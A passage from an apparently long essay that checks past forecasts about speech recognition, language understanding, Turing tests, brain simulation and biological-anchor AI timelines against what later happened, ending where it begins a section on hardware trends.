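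Technology executives also expected people to switch to speech quickly. Bill Gates told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2008 that within five years Microsoft expected "more Internet searches to be done through speech than through typing". That forecast was at least 13 years too early. In 2009, the specialists predicted that a similar statement about mobile phones would come true in 2025, and by 2021 they had moved the date to 2042.

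Forecasts about captions and official transcripts are harder to judge, because these are useful only if the text is reliable. In 2009 the median forecast for automatic TV captions was 2020. YouTube introduced automatic captions in November 2009, but *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites several studies in which automatic captions did not give deaf and hard-of-hearing readers full access to what people said. The 2009 median for automatic transcription of courts, inquiries and parliaments was 2030, so that forecast is still open. Harrington and colleagues report that British probation and police services have started using automatic transcription, but that official guidance requires a person to check the result.

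### Late on capability, mixed on adoption

| Statement | 2009 median | Best date for the event | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 2035 | 2016 or 2022 | +19 or +13 |
| Translating telephones | 2040 | 2014 | +26 |
| Ten-minute phone conversation | 2050 | probably by 2026 | at least +24 |
| Hidden Markov models abandoned | 2033 | by 2025 | at least +8 |
| n-grams abandoned | 2045 | by 2025 | at least +20 |
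| Voice recognition common at home | 2020 | between 2015 and 2021 | −1 to +5 |
| Most phone searches by speech | 2025 | not yet | at best −1 |
| Flight booking by voice | 2022 | not yet | at best −4 |
| Most text dictated | never | not yet | none |

The 2009 respondents were clearly too pessimistic about what machines would be able to do. The three statements on this subject, as interpreted here, came true more than a decade before the median date. These three errors are not independent, because the respondents did not foresee how much deep learning would improve speech technology, and this affected their answers about accuracy, translation and conversation, as well as those about the old methods.

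The evidence that the 2009 respondents were too optimistic about adoption is weaker. They expected voice booking and spoken phone searches too early, but so far only by a few years, and many answered "never". They were about right on voice recognition at home, which became common after Amazon put its Echo speaker on general sale in June 2015. The evidence is stronger for the respondents of 1997 and 2003. They expected most automated telephone menus to accept speech by 2002 and 2008 respectively, but in a 2012 survey, only 18% of call centres with such menus used speech recognition. By 2009 the specialists had seen people ignore several products that worked reasonably well, and had become more careful about predicting what the public would use.

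## Written language: the expected return of rules and knowledge

Programs for written language relied on the same n-grams as speech recognisers, and by 2011 some researchers thought these simple statistics would bring little further improvement. They included Kenneth Church, who had helped bring statistical methods into the field around 1990.

### The pendulum

In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) describes language research as swinging between two camps about every twenty years. Rationalists explain language through rules and structure, while empiricists rely on the statistics of what people say and write. Empiricists dominated in the 1950s, rationalists in the 1970s, and empiricists again from the 1990s. For the 2010s, Church wrote "A Return to Rationalism?"

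The cycle itself is weak evidence. Three phases make only one and a half cycles, and Church admitted that he drew the curve "to make a point" rather than fitting it to data. A reviewer objected that a twenty-year rhythm implies a rationalist peak in the 1930s, when both camps were prominent.

He explained the swings more convincingly. His generation had turned to statistics after a collapse in funding, because simple methods gave reliable results on easy problems. He argued that once researchers had solved those, they would have to face what simple statistics can't capture. He also worried that students wouldn't recognise these limits, because textbooks had mostly dropped the old criticisms.

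The linguist Noam Chomsky made one of these criticisms in the 1950s. N-grams miss links between distant words, and even hidden Markov models can't handle unlimited nesting. In "the man who said that S is arriving today", S can be any sentence, including another one of the same form. A program has to keep track of every open clause, and one with a fixed number of states will run out of them if the nesting is deep enough. Church conceded that people rarely nest clauses more than two or three deep.

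Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made the other criticism in 1969. It concerns classifiers that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Church gave an example from customer comments collected by the telephone company AT&T. An insult such as "Mickey Mouse" was good news for AT&T if it described a competitor and bad news if it described AT&T. Praise works the other way round. Suppose a program gives each comment the score

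a × I + b × U + c

where I is 1 for an insult and 0 for praise, U is 1 if the comment is about AT&T and 0 if it is about a competitor, and a positive score means good news. The weights then have to satisfy four conditions:

- Praise of a competitor is bad news: c < 0
- An insult to AT&T is bad news: a + b + c < 0
- An insult to a competitor is good news: a + c > 0
- Praise of AT&T is good news: b + c > 0

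Adding the two "bad news" conditions gives a + b + 2c < 0, and adding the two "good news" conditions gives a + b + 2c > 0, so no weights can satisfy both.

A neural network with an extra layer solves this problem easily, because one unit can respond to insults to competitors and another to praise of AT&T. Church mentioned such layers only in passing, as a possible concession to Minsky and Papert. He accurately described the limits of the popular methods but didn't expect another method that learns from data to overcome them.

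His most concrete forecast, that translation programs would use "richer and richer linguistic representations", was wrong. From about 2016, the leading programs were neural networks that learned from pairs of sentences without a grammar written by linguists. He also expected speech recognisers to need information about which syllable a speaker stresses. This forecast is hard to score because a network may use stress without being designed to. He was right that the next generation would probably improve on n-grams.

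Church gave no deadlines and put a question mark on the return to rationalism. He wrote that he was not taking a side on Chomsky's objections, only asking universities to teach both sides. It would be unfair to count his forecast as a confident prediction that failed, but anyone who planned a career around it would have been poorly prepared for the following decade.

### The case for data

Two years earlier, three Google researchers had argued for the opposite approach in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009). They proposed using new algorithms to build "high-quality models" from large amounts of unlabelled, noisy data. In 2006 Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text, a million times as much as a standard collection from the 1960s. The text was full of errors, but they thought its size more than made up for that.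 They wrote that it could support a complete model for certain tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the ...".

Their main evidence was that simple models with a lot of data kept beating elaborate models with less. One example was a program by Efros, who later made the gelato bet, and James Hays. It removed an unwanted object from a photograph and filled the hole with a piece of another photograph. The program worked badly when it had thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well when it had millions.

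Halevy and colleagues advised readers to choose a method "that can use unsupervised learning on unlabeled data". Today's language models do this in the main stage of their training. But the researchers were wrong about what the models would look like. They distrusted abstract representations that a program finds for itself, because these are hard to learn and to check, and preferred to work with words as they are. They also favoured models that keep all the data over models that summarise it in a limited set of numbers. A large language model summarises its data in this way, and it represents each word by a long list of numbers that it learns for itself.

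*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* proposed that many tasks had a threshold, perhaps around a billion examples, beyond which a collection covers nearly everything that matters. Google Research's later *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* reports that performance in computer vision grew with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling added about the same improvement. This result fits steady growth better than a threshold.

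The 2009 article can't be scored for timing because it names no date or level of accuracy, but it deserves credit for identifying the main ingredient. It also called the choice between hand-written grammars and n-grams a "false dichotomy", which is a good objection to Church's pendulum.

### A test meant to resist statistics

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern made the most explicit bet on knowledge in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass as a person in conversation, with questions about pronouns. In their best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," the program has to decide what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "big".

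The test gives a program only one version of each pair, chosen at random. If the program follows the rule that a pronoun usually refers to the subject of the sentence, it will answer "the trophy" for either version and be right for only one, so it will score 50% on average. The same is true of any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word.

The changed word alone could still give away the answer. In a sentence about a racecar and a school bus, "fast" points to the racecar because the two words often appear together. The three researchers ruled out sentences like this. Trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so the researchers reasoned that a person must picture one object going into the other. They concluded that access to a large collection of text "would likely not help much".

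"The Winograd Schema Challenge" called the knowledge-based approach "the most likely path to success". Programmers would write down facts about space, time, emotions and social life in a formal language, along with procedures for reasoning about them. The paper added that if statistics over large collections of text worked better, "so be it". It gave neither a date nor a probability.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the challenge's only contest, held in 2016. The prize on offer was $25,000, according to Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted the contest. Six programs attempted a qualifying round of 60 pronoun questions, taken mostly from published writing. The best scored 58%. Most of the others used hand-coded knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

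| Date | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronoun questions in the contest | 58% |
| 2018 | 285 Winograd sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 of those sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | Winograd sentences not published before | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | the same 273 sentences as in May | 90.1% |

People score about 95% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) calls the 57.1% of 2018 the first result better than chance, but even that may be partly luck. Kocijan and colleagues note that if ten programs guess at random, the chance that the best one scores above 55% is more than one in three. The real rise happened within 2019 and came from neural networks trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

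### Understanding, or a flawed test?

Levesque and his co-authors wrote in 2012 that anything answering correctly would very probably be "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". By that standard, the programs had succeeded. Someone who accepted that standard before 2019 needs a good reason to reject it afterwards.

Kocijan and his co-authors, who include two of the three original proposers, think there are good reasons. In 37 of the 273 sentences, a simple association between words gives the answer. For example, people talk about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees. Elazar and colleagues blamed the high scores on lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and answers that had leaked into the training text. When they corrected for these problems, scores fell significantly. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation.

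However, simple associations can't explain most of the result. A program that got all 37 easy sentences right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. The best program of November 2019 got about 246 right, so even if it got all the easy ones right, it also got 89% of the others right. Leaked answers probably don't explain the 89.0% score of June 2019 either, because the test sentences came from an unpublished collection. But these programs had special training on similar questions, so they may have learned to handle pronouns without being able to use the same knowledge elsewhere.

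The 2012 forecast was wrong whether or not the programs understood the sentences. Either learning from text was enough for understanding, or statistics was enough to pass a test meant to resist it. Kocijan and his co-authors admit that the result went against their "expectations and predictions". The mistake was treating statistics as counts of which words appear together. A network can learn how "fit", "because" and "big" combine in a sentence, even though none of these words gives the answer alone.

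Some people predicted this. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%. Both forecasts were good, though neither included a date, and the only source for Hovy's is the recollection of someone who was there.

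### Predicting the next word

Training a large language model takes three steps, which a program repeats over up to trillions of words:

1. Split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. Have the network read part of the text and give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. Compare these probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights to make it more likely.

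Predicting the next word is a form of self-supervised learning. The networks that beat the Winograd test in 2019 used another form, filling in missing words. To turn a next-word predictor into an assistant, engineers train it on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or checking programs rate highly.

The simple task of predicting the next word can teach a network about the world. If a text begins "The potatoes are on top of the flour, so first you have to move the", the next word is probably "potatoes". A network that has learned that you have to move the things on top to reach what is under them will predict this word more reliably than one that has learned only grammar.

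In 2010, researchers knew next-word prediction mainly as something n-gram models did inside speech recognisers and translation programs. Neural versions existed but were too slow to train on large amounts of text. Most people who wanted machines to understand language looked for methods with more explicit structure. In September 2014 the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, quoted by Nautilus, said he would spend a billion dollars on a "NASA-size program" for language. He was right that a lot of money would go into language, but he was attracted by "highly structured inference problems".

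Even Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and later helped lead the work on GPT at OpenAI, was unsure about unsupervised learning while he was still at Google. O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* summarises his view that it was "still a mystery", though understanding it could transform the field.

### The compression argument

A small group did have a reason to expect a lot from prediction. An ideal compression program spends −log₂ p bits on a word to which it gave probability p. A word with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs about 10. The total for a text is therefore

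L = −Σ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the program gave to the i-th word before seeing it. Apart from the units, this is the quantity that a language model's training reduces. Better prediction and better compression are the same thing.

The step from compression to intelligence is the controversial one. In 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter started a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia, on the grounds that a program needs to understand a text to compress it very well. In 2011 Sutskever, James Martens and Hinton trained a network to predict text one character at a time. They repeated Hutter's idea that perfect compression would require something equivalent to intelligence, but labelled it as speculation. Levesque and his co-authors gave one sentence to a related proposal, a 2010 intelligence test that used "minimum length learning", and described it as a very different approach.

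The obvious objection is that most of the savings come from spelling, grammar and stock phrases. Knowing whether a trophy fits in a suitcase helps predict perhaps one word in thousands, so a program could keep improving for years without learning it. The argument includes no estimate of how much data or computing power a program would need to get beyond these easier savings. Hutter and the three researchers of 2011 named a promising direction but did not predict when a machine trained this way would be able to hold a conversation or pass an exam. They were closer to being right about the method than Church or the designers of the Winograd test.

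### Conversation tests

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questioning. In 2014 the organisers of an event in his memory announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed his test. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), the organisers had mistaken Turing's prediction for a pass mark. The chatbot also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for odd answers.

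*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provided stronger evidence. Each questioner exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act as an introverted young person who uses slang, questioners chose it 73% of the time, compared with 36% without that persona. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o without a persona.

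Jones and Bergen first published their results in 2025, so Turing's date was about 25 years too early. But the comparison with ELIZA is a good reason not to treat the test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o contained far more knowledge than ELIZA but scored no better, while changing GPT-4.5's persona doubled its score. Questioners mostly made small talk, and they most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their verdict.

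Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result when they removed the time limit. Only one of 37 questioners mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the person, and the researchers suggested that short games might explain the earlier successes. The model's age is probably a better explanation, because when Jones and Bergen extended their games to fifteen minutes, questioners correctly identified GPT-5 with a persona only 41% of the time.

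A Finnish experiment from May 2026 also had no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 final judgments, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but in the 23 rounds where they explicitly gave that reason, they were right twice and wrong 15 times. The sample is small, and the program matched the length of its answers to the person's, which may have helped it. Still, two researchers who study this subject underestimated a language model for much the same reason as their predecessors. They assumed that it couldn't pick up something people learn by living among others.

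### Broad examinations

Conversation tests reveal little about what a model knows, so researchers also use difficult exams. Phan and colleagues introduced one of these, Humanity's Last Exam, in early 2025. It covers many academic disciplines, and the best model at the time scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with access to tools. The two scores aren't quite comparable, but tools alone can't explain such a large rise.

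The exam also avoids one weakness of the Winograd test, which had only one kind of question, with two possible answers. In 2022 Kocijan and his co-authors suggested that a better test of common sense might require a program to discuss a long document freely or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. People now use language models for both every day. The models still make mistakes that a person wouldn't, but their abilities didn't come from a hand-written store of everyday facts. Explicit rules have returned in a smaller role, when a model uses a conventional program to run a calculation or check a proof.

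## Brain simulation and comparisons with the brain

Church and the designers of the Winograd test looked to linguistics and logic for what statistical programs lacked. Other researchers looked to the brain, the only known example of general intelligence. Some planned to simulate it cell by cell and expected the simulation to be intelligent. Some estimated its computing power and used the estimate to predict when machines would match it. Others copied only one feature of its structure.

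### A human brain in ten years

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a detailed, working artificial human brain was possible within ten years, as the BBC's *Artificial brain '10 years away'* reported. He directed Blue Brain, a project in Lausanne that was building a computer model of rat brain tissue. Its model neurons had dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals, and the membrane channels that control electrical activity. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Markram expected the finished machine to be conscious and talk back to him.

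The plan was attractive because it needed no theory of intelligence. If every part behaves like the real one and the connections are right, the whole should behave like a brain, even if nobody understands why. But this works only if the builders know which details matter. The 2010 Scientific American article *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* objected that biological details are nearly infinite in number and that many are unknown.

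In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with Markram as director and a promise of €1 billion. He said it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, which in effect moved his deadline from 2019 to 2023. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that more than 150 scientists signed a letter in 2014 criticising the project's management and scientific direction, and that the next year its board voted to disband the three-person executive committee, which included Markram.

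The project received €607 million and ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. Its researchers produced a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions and a map of one part of the hippocampus. The map contains about 5 million neurons, or about one in 20,000 of the brain's neurons, and 40 billion synapses, the connections between neurons. The researchers also built models of individual patients' brains, which a French trial with 356 people is testing as a guide for epilepsy surgery.

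A panel working for the European Commission judged the project a success. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) gives the project's objective as building a shared computing infrastructure for brain research, and the project delivered one. By that standard the verdict is reasonable, though the Commission was also the project's main funder. But Markram's forecast was about simulating a brain, and it failed. The date error is at best −7 years for his 2009 statement and at best −3 years for the later one. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have been funded without such an ambitious goal. The ten-year promise is therefore poor evidence of what neuroscientists in general expected, and many of them were sceptical from the start.

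### The cat-scale simulation

Four months after Markram's announcement, Dharmendra Modha of IBM presented a simulation with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It had over a billion neurons and about nine trillion synapses, and ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work because it wanted brain-like computer chips.

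Modha (2009) describes the program's neurons as single points that added up their inputs, fired, and fired less readily if the input continued. The synapses could change in strength, and the connections followed statistics from studies of the cat's cortex. When the researchers stimulated the model, activity spread through it much as it does in real brains.

But the model had no dendrites, eyes or muscles, and it lacked the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. It couldn't do anything that a cat does. A film of the simulation showed the IBM logo spreading through the network as a pattern of activity, but the network wasn't learning to recognise the logo. The simulation ran at least 80 times slower than a real brain.

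Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that the announcement was a hoax and that the model was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity", as eWeek reported. He was not a neutral critic. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* says that IBM had been his partner on Blue Brain since 2005, and that the relationship deteriorated when Modha started a competing project there.

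Markram was right that the model was nothing like a cat's brain, but Modha had told interviewers that it was only "cat-scale". Modha's achievement was in computing, and he won a supercomputing prize for it. According to IEEE Spectrum, nobody in 2009 could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water. The argument about realism turned out to matter little for AI, since the units in AlexNet, three years later, were simpler than the ones Markram had dismissed.

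Modha also gave a date. He predicted that a human-scale simulation in close to real time might become possible in 2019, on a machine with a speed of one exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations a second. His figures show where this came from. The largest run covered 4.5% of the human cortex at 1/83 of real speed, on a machine that did 0.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scaling up gives

0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 83 / 0.045 ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁸

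The trend in supercomputer performance suggested that machines would reach that speed in 2019. The first machine to reach an exaflop on the standard test did so in 2022, so the hardware forecast was about three years too early. The required speed was also uncertain, because elsewhere in the same announcement Modha described the simulation as 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. Using 1,000 in the calculation gives a required speed of 11 exaflops.

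In November 2012 Modha's team ran a network with 137 trillion synapses, within the range of estimates for a human brain. But *10¹⁴* (Modha, 2012) stated that this was not a biologically realistic simulation of the brain. The network had about 530 billion neurons, several times the human number, but only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 5,000 in his earlier models.

The simulation also ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so it didn't fulfil the 2009 forecast early. In a later article, Modha estimated that running it in real time would take 12 gigawatts, compared with the 20 watts the brain uses.

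### How much computing does a brain do?

Simulating a brain was only one way to get a date from it. A forecaster could also estimate the brain's computing power, find the year in which machines would match it, and assume that programmers would by then know how to use it. A common estimate treats each signal arriving at a synapse as a piece of arithmetic:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × firing rate × operations per signal

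With 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses on each, ten signals a second and one operation per signal, the estimate is 10¹⁵ operations a second. All of these inputs are uncertain. The two textbook estimates that Modha cites of the total number of synapses differ by a factor of four. Neurons in one of his simulations fired 8.1 times a second on average, whereas a typical real neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second. The number of operations per signal depends on how much of the chemistry matters, so the 100 in the last row is only illustrative.

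| Synapses in total | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 | 1 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 200 | 100 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

The last answer is about 10,000 times the first. If computing power doubles every two years, that difference moves the forecast date by 27 years. Using the top firing rate is probably a mistake, because most neurons fire far more slowly most of the time, but the range is still large without it.

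In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), which appeared online in 2009, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina rather than by counting synapses. The retina's circuits detect edges and movement, making about ten detections a second in each of about a million small regions of the image. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a program needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this circuitry, so he multiplied by that ratio and rounded up to 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

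This method cleverly ties the estimate to something engineers had programmed, but it assumes that every gram of brain does as much useful computing as a gram of retina. Moravec had no direct evidence for that.

Home computers in 2008 ran about 10¹⁰ instructions a second, so they had to become 10,000 times faster. Moravec expected this to take 20 or 30 years and predicted machines with human intellectual abilities by 2040, a date that has not yet arrived. He also predicted that by 2010 human-sized robots with minds like a lizard's would be able to do almost any simple chore, such as dusting or taking out the rubbish.

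No such robot existed in 2010, although computers were fast enough by Moravec's measure. He estimated that matching a lizard's mind takes 20,000 million instructions a second, and the article mentions desktop machines that already reached 50,000 million. He had written that his assumption would be in doubt if robots still lacked some skill once they had the computing power of the whole brain. Household chores were an early example of such a skill, although the computing power in this case matched only a lizard's brain.

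The article, including its forecast, largely repeats one that Moravec published in 1999. In a 1988 book, he had estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected human-level AI around 2010. The supercomputer Modha used in 2009 was already about 50 times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain, but human-level AI did not appear.

David Bader, a supercomputing specialist at Georgia Tech, made a narrower forecast in June 2012, when Google announced its cat experiment. The Google researchers had noted that the human visual cortex was a million times larger than their network. Bader replied that the scale of the full visual cortex "may be within reach before the end of the decade" (Markoff, 2012, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?*).

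If Bader meant trained networks, he was far off. Networks would have had to double in size every four and a half months to grow a million times larger by the end of 2019. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had 175 billion weights, about 175 times as many connections as Google's network. If he meant simulations of simplified neurons, Modha's team exceeded that scale within five months. The factor of a million is also doubtful, since a million times a billion connections is at least four times the textbook estimates for the whole brain.

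Andrew Ng, who led the Google experiment with Jeff Dean, called the comparison between a network's weights and synapses "loose and frankly awful". He also suspected that scaling up existing algorithms wouldn't be enough, which was too pessimistic for object recognition. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in autumn 2012 with an old training method, more labelled data and a bigger network.

### Biological anchors

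The most careful version of the argument came after the period, in a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on when "transformative AI" would arrive. In AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defines this as software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Moravec had compared the speed of a computer with the speed of a brain. Cotra instead asked how much computation it would take to train a brain-like system, which is a far larger number. Her method had four steps:

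1. Make several estimates of the computation needed for training, each "anchored" to something in biology. Some start from the brain's computing power and vary how long each task takes, since a system that gets feedback only after weeks of work needs more computation per lesson. Another adds up the computation in all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution.
2. Give each estimate a weight according to how plausible it seems, and combine them.
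3. Forecast how much computation the largest project could afford each year, given the price of chips, willingness to spend, and better algorithms that get more out of the same hardware.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Unlike Markram or Moravec, Cotra gave probabilities and published her assumptions, so readers could change one and see how that affected the date.

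Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, replied that "this trick just never works". He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at that level of knowledge. Only the first follows a steady trend. He compared forecasting the date from the brain's computation to predicting the first intelligent machine's electricity use from the brain's 20 watts. He also cited an old joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away, which is almost exactly where Cotra's report had put it.

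Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. Yudkowsky proposed checking this against the past. If it were true, the methods of 2006 should have been enough to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. The evidence from Go supports Yudkowsky here. By a rough calculation from Grace's data, even AlphaGo's rivals of 2015 would have needed nearly 2,000 times their computing power to match it.

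Defenders of the report answered that it didn't assume AI would arrive by the route it described. They argued that once one expensive route becomes affordable, someone has probably found either that route or a cheaper one, so the estimate is a loose upper limit on the date. They added that the failure of earlier forecasts of "a few decades" wouldn't discredit this one if human-level AI does arrive in the 2030s. These are fair replies to the joke about thirty years, but they don't establish whether the date is 2030 or 2050.

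Cotra soon moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier, as Stein-Perlman (2022) notes in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for what would count as transformative. She had also come to think that training on short tasks might be enough.

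### What went wrong with the anchors?

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and blamed most of its error on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year. Her estimate came mainly from a single paper, which measured how much less computation later networks needed to match AlexNet. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, and progress on harder tasks was faster. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part than on any other.

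Small differences in yearly growth become large when the gap is wide. Alexander puts the distance to human-level AI in 2020 at around twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10¹². If usable computation grows by a factor g each year, closing the gap takes

12 / log₁₀ g years

He gives g as 3.6 in the forecasts and 10.7 in reality. At constant growth, the forecast rate takes 22 years and the actual rate takes 12. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 1.3 to 3.0 times a year, reduces the 22 years to 13. So the biological estimates, the most disputed part of the report, were not the main reason for its late date.

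A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), argues that this is too lenient on the method. Chaining five rough guesses can work well if each is off by a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel and the result is off by a factor of about five. But chaining fails if one of the guesses has no connection to the question. Nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor, and the reply takes this as a sign that the whole process was detached from reality. Alexander had pointed out that removing the extreme anchors hardly changes the date. The reply compares this to an economist whose wild best and worst cases happen to average out to a normal forecast, which is no reason to trust the economist.

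The reply also says that Yudkowsky's forecast was much better. He was probably right to expect AI earlier, but his reasons were only partly right. He thought AI would come by a route that Cotra's model didn't describe, whereas the large gains since 2020 have come mostly from bigger neural networks and better ways of training them. The main exception is letting a model use more computation while it answers, and Alexander's account and the reply differ on how much that changed. Yudkowsky also named mixture-of-experts, in which only some parts of a network work on each input, as a technique he didn't expect to succeed, but many large language models now use it.

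Both 2026 assessments compare Cotra's date with later forecasts because transformative AI as she defined it hasn't arrived. None of her deadlines has passed, so it is too early to compute a Brier score. If human-level AI comes around 2030, the date Moravec gave in 1988 will have been about 20 years too early and Cotra's about 20 years too late, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of years wouldn't fix the method.

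### Copying the visual cortex

Convolutional networks are modelled on the brain in a much more limited way. Around 1960, physiologists found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular angle and place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a slightly larger area. A convolutional network imitates the first kind with filters and the second with pooling, which keeps only the strongest of several neighbouring responses. If four neighbouring responses are 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the pooled output is 0.9, and it stays 0.9 if the edge shifts slightly within the group.

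Repeating these steps gives a hierarchy like the one in the visual cortex, in which the exact position of a shape matters less at each stage. Designers ignored nearly everything else about the brain, including its spikes and chemistry.

The McGovern Institute's *In one aspect of vision, computers catch up to primate brain* describes an experiment that James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT reported in December 2014, comparing artificial networks with the brains of macaque monkeys. The researchers put electrodes in the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and briefly showed them pictures. Each picture produced a pattern of activity across the recorded neurons, and a list of numbers when given to an artificial network. The researchers then checked how well each set of patterns grouped similar objects together. The best network, from New York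 University, did as well as the monkeys' neurons.

This result covers only what a monkey can recognise at a glance. The networks sent signals only from the image towards the answer, while the brain also has many connections running the other way, which a monkey can use when it looks for longer.

As far as the published record shows, no neuroscientist had predicted a date for the result. Less than three years earlier, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, called the brain's algorithm "little-understood". They proposed testing many candidate models against neural recordings and human behaviour. They expected faster progress towards explaining human abilities, but did not say when a model would match the cortex. Tan, Leibo and Poggio's forecast a few months later came closer, but it was about accuracy on image tests, not neurons.

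DiCarlo and colleagues got the general form of object recognition right. The brain recognizes an object in less than a fifth of a second, which leaves time for only a short series of steps. They concluded that signals mostly flow forward through a chain of stages, each of which makes objects easier to tell apart. The networks of 2014 worked in much the same way.

They were less successful at predicting how a machine would learn to do this. They suggested that the brain learns without labels, by treating images that appear close together in time as views of the same object. Wang and Gupta later used a similar idea to train a network on videos, but the networks that matched the monkeys had learned from millions of pictures that people had labelled.

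DiCarlo took the 2014 result as a sign that neuroscientists understood this part of the brain fairly well. His conclusion is only partly convincing, because networks with the same basic structure had existed since the 1990s without matching the cortex. Charles Cadieu, who led the study, attributed the networks' recent success to graphics chips and large labelled data sets, and said researchers still knew little about what allowed the networks to tell objects apart.

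## Chips and supercomputers: what hardware forecasts got right

Moravec's and Modha's dates both depended on how fast computers would become, but Moravec's also required assumptions about minds and software. A forecast of hardware alone does not require them, so it can be right even if an AI forecast based on it is wrong.

Hardware forecasters could also extrapolate from decades of regular measurements. But one of the main trends had broken a few years before 2008.

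### Why clock speeds stopped rising

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip would double every year. Later versions of Moore's law give a doubling time of 18 months or two years. Dally (2009) points out in *The Future of GPU Computing* that Moore did not predict how fast processors would run.

For a long time smaller transistors were also faster, and they used less power. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, use the standard formula for a chip's power:

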